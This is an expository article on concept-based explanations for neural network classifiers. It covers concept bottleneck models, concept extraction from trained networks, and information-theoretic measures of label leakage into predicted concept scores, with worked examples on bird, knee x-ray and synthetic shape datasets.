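# Concept-based explanations when concepts and task labels are correlated

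## Concept bottlenecks, extracted models and label leakage

Concept-based explanation is a branch of machine learning that explains a classifier's output through properties people can name. A neural network that identifies bird species from photographs normally computes the species from the pixels through intermediate numbers that mean nothing to a birdwatcher. A concept-based method adds an intermediate step that uses named properties, such as wing colour and beak shape. Each property is a concept and has a true value for every photograph; for example, the wing is either red or not. The species is the task label, which is what the classifier has to predict. A user who sees "red wing, hooked beak" beside the prediction can check both properties against the picture.

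The concepts people choose are nearly always related to the label. Birdwatchers name wing colour because it helps tell species apart, so wing colour and species are statistically dependent. This dependence makes the concept useful in an explanation, but it also makes the explanation hard to check, because a "red wing" score may track the wing colour, the species or both, and the two agree on most photographs.

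### The two-stage model and its training

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea for building such a classifier. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. An encoder g takes the input x and outputs k numbers, ĉ = g(x), one for each concept. A label predictor f takes only those numbers and outputs the label, ŷ = f(ĉ), so any information about x that f uses must pass through ĉ. Koh and colleagues built CBMs by resizing a layer of an ordinary network to k units and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept. Training requires examples with both concept annotations and task labels, but at test time the model needs only the input. They tested the design on knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing to predict a grade of osteoarthritis, and on CUB, a benchmark of bird photographs from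 200 species.

The loss Lc measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true ones, and the loss Ly does the same for the label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of minimising these losses over the training data.

| Training | Encoder g minimises | Label predictor f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Lc(g(x), c) | Ly(f(c), y), on the true concepts |
| Sequential | Lc(g(x), c) | Ly(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
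| Joint | Ly(f(g(x)), y) + λ Lc(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

Under independent training, f learns from true concepts but receives predicted ones at test time, so its inputs contain errors that were absent from training. Sequential training lets f adjust to those errors, and the encoder still learns nothing from the task labels. In joint training, the label loss also updates the encoder and so changes the concepts it learns. The weight λ controls how strongly joint training penalizes departures from the true concept values. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ goes to infinity and reduces to training an ordinary network as λ goes to zero, because the concept loss drops out.

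Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. On the birds, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of species, compared with 24.3% for the sequential model, 24.0% for the independent model and 17.5% for a network with no concepts. Joint training thus recovered most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, because it could alter the concepts in ways that help predict the label. This freedom is also a main source of the leakage problems described below.

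### Forms of predicted concept, and interventions

The values in ĉ can be hard concepts, soft concepts or logits. A hard concept is a 0 or a 1, usually a probability rounded at 0.5. A soft concept is the probability itself. A logit is the unbounded number ℓ that the network computes before the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), maps it to a probability. Logits of 2 and 6 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.998, and both round to 1. The sigmoid loses no information, since every probability corresponds to exactly one logit. Rounding keeps only which side of 0.5 the probability was on, so a label predictor that receives soft concepts or logits can exploit detail that hard concepts lack. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 works on CBMs in *What's in the Bottle?* and found that continuous values clearly dominate.

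*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduces a richer bottleneck, intended to have more capacity when the annotated concepts do not suffice for the task. For every concept and every input, a concept embedding model (CEM) computes one vector for the concept being present (ĉ⁺), one for it being absent (ĉ⁻), and a probability p that it is present. The label predictor receives the mixture p ĉ⁺ + (1 − p) ĉ⁻ for each concept.

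An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time and recomputes the label with f. For example, a radiologist who sees that a predicted bone spur is an image artefact can overwrite the value of that concept. With hard or soft concepts, the true value can be substituted directly. A logit has no "true" value, so Koh and colleagues set it to the 5th percentile of its training distribution when the concept is absent and to the 95th when it is present. In a CEM, the user changes p. If the model predicted p = 0.1 for a concept that is present, setting p to 1 changes the label predictor's input for that concept from 0.1 ĉ⁺ + 0.9 ĉ⁻ to ĉ⁺. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root mean square error of the grade, which ranges from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

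Interventions can also be used to answer "what if" questions about the model. In an example from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, changing the size of a black bird with a black beak from medium to large, with the other concepts fixed, may change the prediction from crow to raven. This answer is valid only if the label predictor f has no other access to the image. Some designs add a side channel, a path from the input to the label predictor that bypasses the named concepts. Correcting one concept then no longer isolates its effect because, as Koh and colleagues point out, the side channel may also carry information about that concept.

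A CBM needs its concepts from the start of training. *Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) presents concept-based model extraction (CME), which starts from a network that has already learned the task. CME learns to predict concept values from the network's hidden layers, then fits a simple model, such as a decision tree, to reproduce the network's outputs from those values. The extracted model has the same two-stage form as a CBM, but its purpose is to describe an existing network.

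### Entropy, mutual information and incomplete concept sets

In information theory, the entropy of a label, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures in bits how uncertain the label is. A label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has an entropy of one bit, and a label that never varies has an entropy of zero. The mutual information between a concept and a label, I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C), measures how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty on average. It is zero when the two are independent and can never exceed H(Y).

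Suppose three independent concepts are each present half the time, and a label equals 1 when at least two of them are present. The label has one bit of entropy. Someone who knows only the first concept can guess the label correctly three times in four, and the mutual information between that concept and the label is about 0.19 bits. The first two concepts determine the label when they agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, the label depends only on the third concept, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first two concepts therefore provide 0.5 bits of information about the label, leaving 0.5 bits of uncertainty.

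If the input reveals all three concepts, those missing 0.5 bits are in the image but not in the annotations, so the concept set is incomplete. Formally, I(Y;X|C) > 0, which means the input X contains information about the label Y beyond what the true concepts C provide. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes incompleteness as the normal case in practice, since annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need.

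Incompleteness is a property of the whole set of concepts, and measuring each concept separately can be misleading about it. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) gives an example in which the concepts are m independent coin tosses and the label is their exclusive-or, so it equals 1 when an odd number of tosses come up 1. All m tosses together determine the label, but any m − 1 of them predict it no better than a random guess. When there are two or more tosses, each one therefore has zero mutual information with the label even though it is needed to predict it.

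With an incomplete set, a CBM may predict the label poorly, or its concept representations may contain what Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, call "impurities" that have nothing to do with the concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, ran the two-out-of-three task just described as an experiment, with synthetic inputs and a jointly trained bottleneck that had units for only two of the three concepts. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive example ranks above a randomly drawn negative one. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875, the theoretical ceiling for those values. The bottleneck model reached 0.999, so its two units had to be carrying the third concept as well. Each unit predicted that concept with an AUC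 of about 0.75, where an uncontaminated unit would score 0.5.

### Definition, co-occurrence and leakage

The link between a concept and a label can score high for three different reasons, only one of which is a fault in the model.

In some tasks the concept defines the label. Kazhdan and colleagues, in their CME work, trained a network on dSprites, a dataset of synthetic images of squares, ellipses and hearts, and for one task used the shape concept as the label. The concept and label then contain the same information, as they should. The link is looser in some medical tasks. Radiologists use bone spurs and joint-space narrowing directly when they grade a knee, so the ten concepts together largely determine the grade, although no single concept does.

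In other cases, the concept and the label are only correlated. Koh and colleagues imagine that knee swelling correlates strongly with the arthritis grade. Inducing swelling in a healthy patient would not give that patient arthritis. A bottleneck model may still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting a mistaken swelling value may still improve the prediction. The explanation "severe, because swollen" then describes the model correctly but the disease incorrectly. Mutual information cannot distinguish this case from the first, since it measures only how well one quantity predicts the other. The difference appears when conditions change, such as at a new hospital, where a definition still holds but a correlation may not.

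Leakage is a property of a trained model, not of the data. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) says that information about the label has leaked into concept i when I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y), meaning that the predicted concept Ĉᵢ shares more information with the label Y than the true concept Cᵢ does. The paper bases its concept-task leakage score on this difference. A strong association between a predicted concept and the label is therefore not evidence of leakage by itself; it has to be compared with the true concept's association. Because I(Ĉᵢ;Y) cannot exceed the label's entropy, H(Y), no leakage about the label is possible under this definition when the true concept fully determines it. The less informative the true concept is about the label, the more leakage is possible.

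Leakage can occur even when concept accuracy is perfect. Suppose two independent concepts are each present half the time, and the label is 1 when at least one of them is present. A soft score for the first concept could be 0.9 whenever that concept is present, 0.4 when only the second is present, and 0.1 when both are absent. Rounded at 0.5, the score is always right. Yet the unrounded score determines the label completely, carrying 0.81 bits of information about it, while the true concept carries 0.31. Parisini and colleagues found this pattern in models trained on a task with this labelling rule. With λ = 0.01, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept. With λ = 1, the effect was milder, and concept accuracy was practically the same as in a model with hard concepts.

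Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed how large label leakage can be on real x-rays. They trained bottleneck models to predict the knee grade, each using a single concept. For the tenth concept, a predictor given the concept's true value had an error of 0.80. The independent model had an error of 0.79 and the sequential model 0.75, but the joint model had 0.44, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts. The joint model's value for that concept carried information about the grade beyond the clinical finding it was supposed to represent.

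Leakage can also occur without joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained an encoder to recognise fours and fives without any access to the task, which was to classify digits as odd or even. Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so their true values carried no information about the label, and a guess would be right half the time. A predictor that used the soft concept scores was right 69% of the time. A soft score, such as the probability that a digit is a four, depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. It therefore also contains information about where the image sits among the rest of the data, which helps predict the label.

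Parisini and colleagues use a hypothetical case from cancer diagnosis to explain why this matters. A tumour's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far the cancer has spread through the body. The two correlate, so a model that predicts both as concepts may let information about the stage leak into its grade score. This leak is between two concepts, but the same comparison with the true values detects it. It would do little visible harm for most patients, because their grade and stage agree. But a patient with mild-looking cells and widespread disease would get too high a grade, and a patient with aggressive-looking cells and an early cancer would get too low a grade. Grade and stage have separate clinical definitions, and doctors need a proper assessment of each to choose a treatment. A pathologist who replaced the faulty grade with the correct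 one might even make the final prediction worse, because this would remove information about the stage that the label predictor relied on.

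## Extracting concepts from a trained network

Many classifiers already in use were trained on task labels without concept annotations. Concept-based model extraction (CME) describes such a network in terms of concepts without retraining it. This works only if the network's hidden layers still encode the concepts, which depends largely on how closely each concept is related to the task label.

### How CME works

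Kazhdan and colleagues call a network concept-decomposable if a model with the two-stage form of a CBM approximates it well. CME tests whether a network has this property. The user needs the trained network, its training data and concept values for a small part of that data. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record the activations of each hidden layer, meaning the numbers that its units output.
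2. For every layer and every concept, fit a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. These classifiers can also learn from inputs that have no concept values. On dSprites, Kazhdan and colleagues used label spreading, which passes known values on to inputs with similar activations.
3. For each concept, keep the classifier with the lowest error rate. Different concepts can therefore come from different layers. Together, the chosen classifiers form the input-to-concept function p̂.
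4. Apply p̂ to all the training data and fit a decision tree or a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the predicted concepts. This is the concept-to-label function q̂.

The extracted model is q̂(p̂(x)). Its fidelity is the share of test inputs it labels the same way as the original network, and its task accuracy is the share it labels correctly. If the original network is inaccurate, a model that copies it closely has high fidelity but low task accuracy.

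CME's main attraction is that it needs few annotations. In their 2021 comparison of concept-based methods, Kazhdan and colleagues found that bottleneck models needed concept values for almost 40% of the training images before they got more than 60% of the values right on average. In slides presenting CME, they list as a limitation that it cannot correct the network it describes. Changing a concept value in the extracted model changes that model's prediction but not the original network.

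### Results on synthetic shapes and bird photographs

The dSprites images cover every combination of shape, scale, rotation and position, so these concepts are independent. Kazhdan and colleagues used 36,864 of the images to train two networks, one to name the shape and another to identify which of the 18 combinations of shape and scale an image showed. Both networks reached 100% accuracy, so each must have learned the concepts its task required. Given concept values for only 100 images, CME predicted the relevant concepts accurately and the irrelevant ones poorly. The extracted models agreed with the shape network on 100% of test images and with the shape-and-scale network on 99.3%.

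Kazhdan and colleagues compared CME with Net2Vec, an earlier method that predicts concepts from the averaged activations of a single convolutional layer. Models built on Net2Vec agreed with the two networks on 24.5% and 38.3% of images. Always answering "square" would have matched the first network about a third of the time, so Net2Vec was a weak baseline on this task.

The CUB bird photographs were harder. The original network identified the species correctly in 82.7% of test photographs. CME received 112 yes-or-no concept values for each of 3,000 photographs (15 per species), about a quarter of the dataset. The comparison included a sequential CBM trained on all the concept annotations. The F1 score in the table combines the share of predicted concepts that are present with the share of present concepts that the model predicts.

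| Result on CUB | CME | Net2Vec | Sequential CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average concept F1 score | 86.3% | 85.9% | 92% |
| Agreement with the original network | 74.4% | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Species accuracy | 70.8% | 69.8% | 75.7% |

Average concept accuracy can hide how many images contain an error. If a model gets each of two concepts right 90% of the time and never gets both wrong on the same image, one image in five has a wrong concept. A label that depends on both concepts will then be right at most 80% of the time. Kazhdan and colleagues therefore also counted the images with at least m wrong concepts. CME got four or more concepts wrong on a quarter of the test photographs.

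They concluded that the bird network was not concept-decomposable and must rely on other information. Low agreement alone would not establish this, because CME may have failed to find concepts that the network does use. Their argument rests on the bottleneck model, which reached only 75.7% even with every annotation. The concept information a model can learn from these photographs therefore seemed too poor to explain 82.7%. That is reasonable evidence, but it assumes that the bottleneck model learned the concepts about as well as any network could.

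### Extraction when the label depends less on the concepts

In 2021, Kazhdan and colleagues directly tested how concept-to-task dependence affects CME. They used the same 36,864 dSprites images, along with 14,000 images from 3dshapes, a dataset of computer-generated scenes that vary in the object's shape, scale and colour, the floor and wall colours, and the viewing angle. They defined three tasks for each dataset.

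- **Shape:** the label is the shape itself, with three possible values in dSprites and four in 3dshapes.
- **Grouped shape:** the label has two values. In dSprites it records whether the shape is a heart, and in 3dshapes it separates the first two shapes from the last two.
- **Exclusive-or (XOR):** the label combines the grouped shape with whether the scale is large. In dSprites it equals 1 for large squares, large ellipses and small hearts, and 0 for everything else.

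For each task, CME received concept values for 500 images, about 1.4% of the dSprites set. Its concept predictors were gradient-boosted trees, which sum the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Kazhdan and colleagues also trained bottleneck models on the concept values of the entire datasets, as an upper bound on concept accuracy.

The extracted models predicted the task label accurately on all three tasks, but their concept accuracy fell as the label depended less on the exact concept values.

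Comparing CME across tasks gives better evidence for this than comparing it with bottleneck models. Across tasks, the method stays the same and CME always has 500 annotated images, whereas CME and the bottleneck model differ in both method and number of annotations on any single task. Still, the tasks differ in more than dependence. The first dSprites task has three classes and the others have two, and XOR is harder to learn than a simple grouping.

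Task accuracy can be high even when concept accuracy is poor, because the later tasks do not need the full concept values. For example, a concept predictor that can distinguish hearts from other shapes, but not squares from ellipses, will name the right shape at most two-thirds of the time, but this does not reduce accuracy on the heart task. In the XOR task, if the predictor can also distinguish only large scales from small ones, it will name the right one of six scales at most a third of the time, but the label can still be right every time. These limits follow from the task definitions and are not measured results.

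### How much the label reveals about a concept

Mutual information measures the dependence between shape and label in these tasks. The three dSprites shapes are equally frequent, so the shape has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. When the label is the shape, their mutual information is also 1.585 bits. The heart label is 1 a third of the time, so its entropy is 0.918 bits. The shape fully determines this label, so their mutual information is also 0.918 bits. In the XOR task, half of the scales count as large, so the label is 1 half the time for every shape, and the shape alone provides no information about it.

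| dSprites task | H(Y) | I(shape;Y) | Divided by H(Y) | Divided by H(shape) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1 | 1 |
| Heart or not | 0.918 | 0.918 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Heart XOR large scale | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns measure dependence in opposite directions. Dividing the mutual information by H(Y) gives the share of the label's uncertainty that the concept removes, which is how Parisini and colleagues normalise their leakage scores. Dividing it by the concept's entropy gives the share of the concept's uncertainty that the label removes. This second ratio is more relevant to extraction, because a network trained only on the label receives no other signal about which shapes to distinguish. It also differs between the first two tasks, while the first ratio is 1 for both even though the heart label no longer distinguishes squares from ellipses. For the grouped task in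 3dshapes, the second ratio is similar, at 0.5, since the label provides one of the two bits needed to identify one of four shapes.

The choice matters even more for the birds. With 200 species of roughly equal frequency, the label has an entropy of about 7.6 bits, while a yes-or-no concept has at most one. Dividing by H(Y) therefore gives at most about 0.13 for a single concept, which makes the concept look almost unrelated to the label. The CME experiments followed the preprocessing of Koh and colleagues, who used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept values. The species then determines each concept completely, so dividing by the concept's entropy gives 1.

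The zeros for XOR are misleading in another way. Scale alone provides only 0.082 bits about the label, since the label is 1 for two thirds of large objects and one third of small ones. Shape and scale together determine the label, so they provide one bit. Measuring each concept separately and adding the results would miss more than 90% of this information.

Partial information decomposition can describe such cases. As *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) explains, it splits the information two variables carry about a target into four non-negative parts: the unique information of each variable, the redundant information that both contain, and the synergistic information available only when they are combined. In the XOR task, the shape alone provides no information about the target, so its unique information and the redundant information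 are both zero. The scale's 0.082 bits are unique to it, and the remaining 0.918 bits are synergistic.

Simpler measures can also miss a concept that the label depends on. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks concepts by their Pearson correlation with the label, which measures how well a straight line relates two variables. The correlation between "is a heart" and the XOR label is zero.

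In the 2021 experiment, once the scale is known, the shape provides 0.918 bits about the XOR label, exactly as much as in the heart task. A network that solves XOR has to distinguish hearts from other shapes somewhere, so a lower shape accuracy in the XOR task than in the heart task would need a further explanation, such as how early the network merges shape with scale.

### What training on the label removes

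When a network is trained on labels, its loss depends only on how well it predicts them. If a square and an ellipse have the same label, the network doesn't need to preserve the difference between them, but it may still do so. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the difference remains.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of objects with varying shapes, textures and colours. They trained networks to name one of these properties while the other two varied independently. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to read all three properties from its upper layers. The classifier did better than chance even on an untrained network. Training made the target property easier to read and the other two harder, although the classifier's accuracy on those two stayed above the chance level of 14.3%. In AlexNet, one of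 the two architectures they tested, the irrelevant properties were easiest to read in the last convolutional layer and became harder to read in the layers after it.

Hermann and Lampinen also varied how strongly a second property was correlated with the target. Over most of the range, the correlated property was no easier to decode than in an untrained network, and often harder. It became slightly easier only when the two properties matched with a probability of 0.9. This result does not necessarily conflict with the gradual decline that Kazhdan and colleagues reported, because the two experiments involve different kinds of dependence. In the dSprites tasks, the shape is part of the label's definition, so the network has to use it. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment, the target property already predicts the label perfectly, so the network does not need the correlated one.

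Even a perfect correlation does not ensure that a network represents a concept. When colour and shape both determined the label, the networks represented colour much more clearly, and shape was harder to decode from some AlexNet layers than it had been before training. Networks can also rely less on the more predictive of two features. Hermann and Lampinen used binary inputs to pair a feature that was easy to compute with one that required an XOR. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature predicted the label 80% of the time and the XOR feature 90%.

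The choice of layer matters because a concept can be unreadable in both early and late layers, for different reasons. In early layers, the information is present but may be too scattered for a simple classifier. *Cause and Effect* (2021) describes a test in which all dog images, and only dog images, had the caption "dog", yet a linear classifier applied to the third layer of AlexNet failed to reveal the relationship between caption and class. Scattered information may also partly explain Net2Vec's poor results on dSprites, because Net2Vec could use only convolutional layers, whereas CME could also use the fully connected layers near the output, where the relevant concepts were well separated. In late layers, the network may have discarded everything except the label. In the XOR task, for example, it may have merged shape and scale into a single answer by the last layer.

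Networks trained on real images also lose concept information, or at least make it harder to read. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read concepts from ordinary networks that had learned only the task. On the birds, these classifiers got 9.3% of concept values wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for bottleneck models. On the knee x-rays, the root mean square error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 to 0.54. The bottleneck models had an advantage because their whole encoder could adapt to the concepts.

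Networks tend to lose concepts they do not need, but not always. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that classifiers recovered properties such as tense and grammatical number from sentence-processing networks about equally well whether or not the task required them. Successfully extracting a concept therefore does not show that the network uses it.

### When the label stands in for the concept

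Concepts that depend only weakly on the task label are hard to extract. When the dependence is strong, extraction can succeed, but the result is hard to interpret. If the label equals the concept, accuracy cannot distinguish a classifier that copies the network's answer from one that finds a separate representation of the concept in an earlier layer, because both predict the concept perfectly.

This is harmless if the concept defines the label, as shape does in the first dSprites task, but it is a problem if the two merely coincide in the data. Suppose that every heart, and no other shape, appeared on a grey background. A network trained to recognise hearts might ignore the background, yet a classifier for "grey background" could score 100% by using the network's information about whether the shape is a heart. The explanation would then wrongly indicate that the network had learned the concept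 of a grey background.

A probe is a classifier that reads a property from a network's hidden activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists among the main problems with probes that they detect correlations instead of causal variables. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when a probe does not need the correlation. They considered activations with separate parts for the concept and the label, where the concept part alone is enough to classify every example correctly. A max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, will still give some weight to the label part if that part also separates those nearest examples correctly, because using it increases the margin. The proof covers linear probes on a frozen network.

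Kumar and colleagues measure dependence between a two-valued concept and a two-valued label by κ, the proportion of examples on which they agree. If κ is 0.8, a probe that reads only the label gets the concept right 80% of the time. Such a probe fails on the examples where concept and label disagree, and this makes a test possible. Their spuriousness score compares the probe's accuracy on those examples with that of a clean probe, trained on examples that all have the same label:

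ψ = |1 − (accuracy of the probe) / (accuracy of the clean probe)|

If the clean probe gets 90% of the disagreeing examples right and the ordinary probe gets 60%, the score is 0.33. A probe that relies on the label no more than the clean one scores about zero. When concept and label always agree, the test can't be run until an experimenter makes or finds disagreeing examples, in this case hearts on white backgrounds and squares on grey ones.

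The CUB results are open to the same doubt, because the species fixes all 112 concept values. One could predict the concepts by looking up the network's predicted species in a table of these values. The network predicted the right species for 82.7% of test photographs, so if the test annotations also follow the species, the lookup would make errors on at most 17.3%. CME made four or more errors on 25%. The lookup could therefore have outperformed CME on this measure without detecting wing colour or beak shape.

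### What a close imitation proves

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested whether scores like fidelity are good evidence that an explanation describes how a network reaches its answers. They studied methods that automatically discover concepts as directions in the final hidden layer of an image classifier, and did not test CME. Researchers often score these methods by training a surrogate, a second model that predicts the network's output from the concept values, and they treat close agreement between the surrogate and the network as evidence that the explanation is faithful.

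Kumar and Ahuja compared a perfect explanation, built from the network's own final-layer weights, with one made of random directions and random importance weights. A sound measure should score the random explanation much worse. One existing measure, whose surrogate has about a million trainable parameters, scored it much better. The surrogate matched the network's top class on 9.0% of images with the perfect explanation and on 97.6% with the random one. Random directions can still preserve much of the information in the activations, and a surrogate of that size can learn to recover the class from it. The linear surrogate that Kumar and Ahuja propose has no trainable parameters, and its agreement fell from 100% with the perfect explanation to 1.3% with the random one.

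Bottlenecks built on top of trained networks show a similar effect. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that the task accuracy of these bottlenecks rises with the number of random concept directions, and that meaningful concepts do only marginally better than random ones.

A surrogate can also choose the same top class as the network while assigning very different class probabilities. When Kumar and Ahuja kept the correct directions and randomised only the importance weights, their linear surrogate still chose the same class as the network on 97.5% of images, but the distance between the two sets of class probabilities was 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. CME's fidelity score compares only the chosen labels, so it would miss such errors.

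CME is better protected than the million-parameter surrogate in one respect, because a person can inspect its concept-to-label function, which is a decision tree or a logistic regression. But its concept predictors are also trained, and they can encode the label instead of the concept. Suppose that, in the XOR task, CME predicts the shape from a layer that retains only the network's final answer. The predictor might then output "square" whenever the answer is 0 and "ellipse" whenever it is 1. It would be right about the shape a third of the time, no better than chance, but a decision tree could still map "square" to 0 and "ellipse" to 1 and match the network perfectly.

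The 2021 experiment's combination of high task accuracy and low concept accuracy could come from this kind of relabelling or from harmless confusion of squares with ellipses. The relabelled shape provides a full bit of information about the XOR label, whereas the prediction of a model that only confuses squares with ellipses provides none, just like the true shape.

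## Measures of label information in concept scores

A concept predictor that relabels shapes is easy to detect because most of its shape predictions are wrong. Leakage is harder to detect when every concept prediction is right. One kind of leakage measure estimates how much information the unrounded scores contain, and the other tests how changing the scores affects the label prediction.

### Equal accuracy, unequal leakage

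Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of bottleneck models with nearly identical concept and task accuracy. They replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values and measured the intervention score:

S_int = A_true − A_model

A_model is the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when it receives the true concepts. A_true is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts from the start. Comparing A_model with A_true instead of 100% avoids counting errors as leakage when they occur because the label predictor is too simple for the task.

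| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | S_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0 |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Both 3dshapes models made almost no mistakes on concepts or labels, but when given the true concepts, one lost no accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. On TabularToy, a synthetic dataset of numerical inputs, the logit model was slightly more accurate than the soft one but lost 30 points when given the true concepts.

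Concept accuracy cannot reveal this difference because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a score falls. Concept AUC is somewhat finer, but it equals 1 whenever every score for a present concept exceeds every score for an absent one, even if the scores within each group vary with the label. Both 3dshapes models had a concept AUC of 1.000.

In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) constructed an extreme case with five concepts. Each score was between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. They divided each range into 16 equal parts, one for each combination of the other four concepts' values, and placed the score in the matching part. Rounding a score gives the correct value for its concept, but the exact score reveals the values of all five.

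The intervention score cannot show which concept leaks, or whether the extra information concerns the label or other concepts. Parisini and colleagues found that it does not work for CEMs, where models with more leakage can respond better to interventions. They treat a poor result as proof of leakage, but do not treat a good result as proof of its absence. Even a poor result may not prove leakage, however. A model that always outputs 0.6 for a present concept and 0.4 for an absent one leaks nothing, but a nonlinear label predictor trained on those two values might still respond badly when an intervention replaces them with 1 and 0.

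### Concept-task and interconcept leakage

Parisini and colleagues proposed two scores that measure the extra information directly. Concept-task leakage (CTL) expresses the extra label information in a predicted concept as a share of the label's entropy:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y))

Interconcept leakage (ICL) compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the two true concepts do:

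ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

A model's CTL is the average over its concepts, and its ICL is the average over pairs of different concepts. The values for individual concepts indicate which ones are risky to correct by hand.

In the earlier example, the label is 1 when at least one of two independent concepts is present, and the true first concept provides 0.311 of the label's 0.811 bits. A score that determines the label provides the other 0.5 bits too, so its CTL is 0.5 / 0.811 = 0.616, the highest possible for this concept.

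The score from that example reaches this maximum. It is 0.9 when its own concept is present, 0.4 when only the other concept is present, and 0.1 otherwise. If both concepts have such scores, each score has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the two share one bit. The ICL is then 1/1.5 = 0.667, although the true concepts are independent. In this example, CTL and ICL measure the same leak, because all the extra label information in the first score is information about the second concept.

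The scores of a real model vary continuously, so their mutual information has to be estimated. Parisini and colleagues used the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which works with distances between data points. For two continuous quantities u and v measured on N inputs, its standard form is:

I(U;V) ≈ ψ(r) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nᵤ + 1) + ψ(nᵥ + 1)]

For each input, the estimator finds the distance to the r-th nearest neighbour in u and v together, then counts the inputs within that distance in u alone (nᵤ) and in v alone (nᵥ). The digamma function ψ behaves much like a logarithm. If u and v are unrelated, many inputs are close in one but not the other, so the counts are high and the estimate is near zero. The more strongly u and v are related, the more the inputs close in one are also close in the other, which lowers the counts and raises the estimate. The method doesn't require an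 extra neural network or dividing the scores into bins.

CTL is easier to interpret than ICL for continuous scores. CTL divides by the entropy of the label, which has a fixed number of possible values, whereas ICL divides by the entropies of the scores. The entropy of a continuous score depends on the score's scale and can be negative, so ICL is guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 only for scores with a finite number of values.

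The zero in the CTL formula also affects what CTL can detect. Parisini and colleagues interpret a negative difference as poor concept learning, but poor learning and leakage can occur together and cancel out. In the example above, a first score that simply copied the second concept would carry 0.311 bits about the label, as much as the true first concept, so its CTL would be zero even though all its information would be about the wrong concept. Concept accuracy would reveal this error, since the first score would be right only half the time.

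### The ceiling on CTL

Since I(Ĉᵢ;Y) cannot exceed H(Y), replacing one with the other in the formula gives the highest CTL that a concept can reach:

CTLᵢ ≤ 1 − I(Cᵢ;Y)/H(Y) = H(Y|Cᵢ)/H(Y)

The maximum possible value is the share of the label's uncertainty that remains once the true concept is known. If the input does not fully determine the label, the limit is lower, because a score computed from the input cannot contain more label information than the input does.

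| Task | Concept | I(C;Y)/H(Y) | Highest possible CTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart or not | Shape | 1 | 0 |
| At least one of two concepts, which agree 90% of the time | Either one | 0.764 | 0.236 |
| At least one of two independent concepts | Either one | 0.384 | 0.616 |
| At least two of three independent concepts | Any one | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| Heart XOR large scale | Shape | 0 | 1 |

CTL has a low ceiling for a concept that already reveals much about the label, so a low CTL for a clinical finding that nearly determines the diagnosis is weak evidence that its score contains no extra information. The score might still contain much information about other findings, which only ICL could detect. The second and third rows also show that correlation between concepts lowers the ceiling, because each concept then reveals part of what the other would add.

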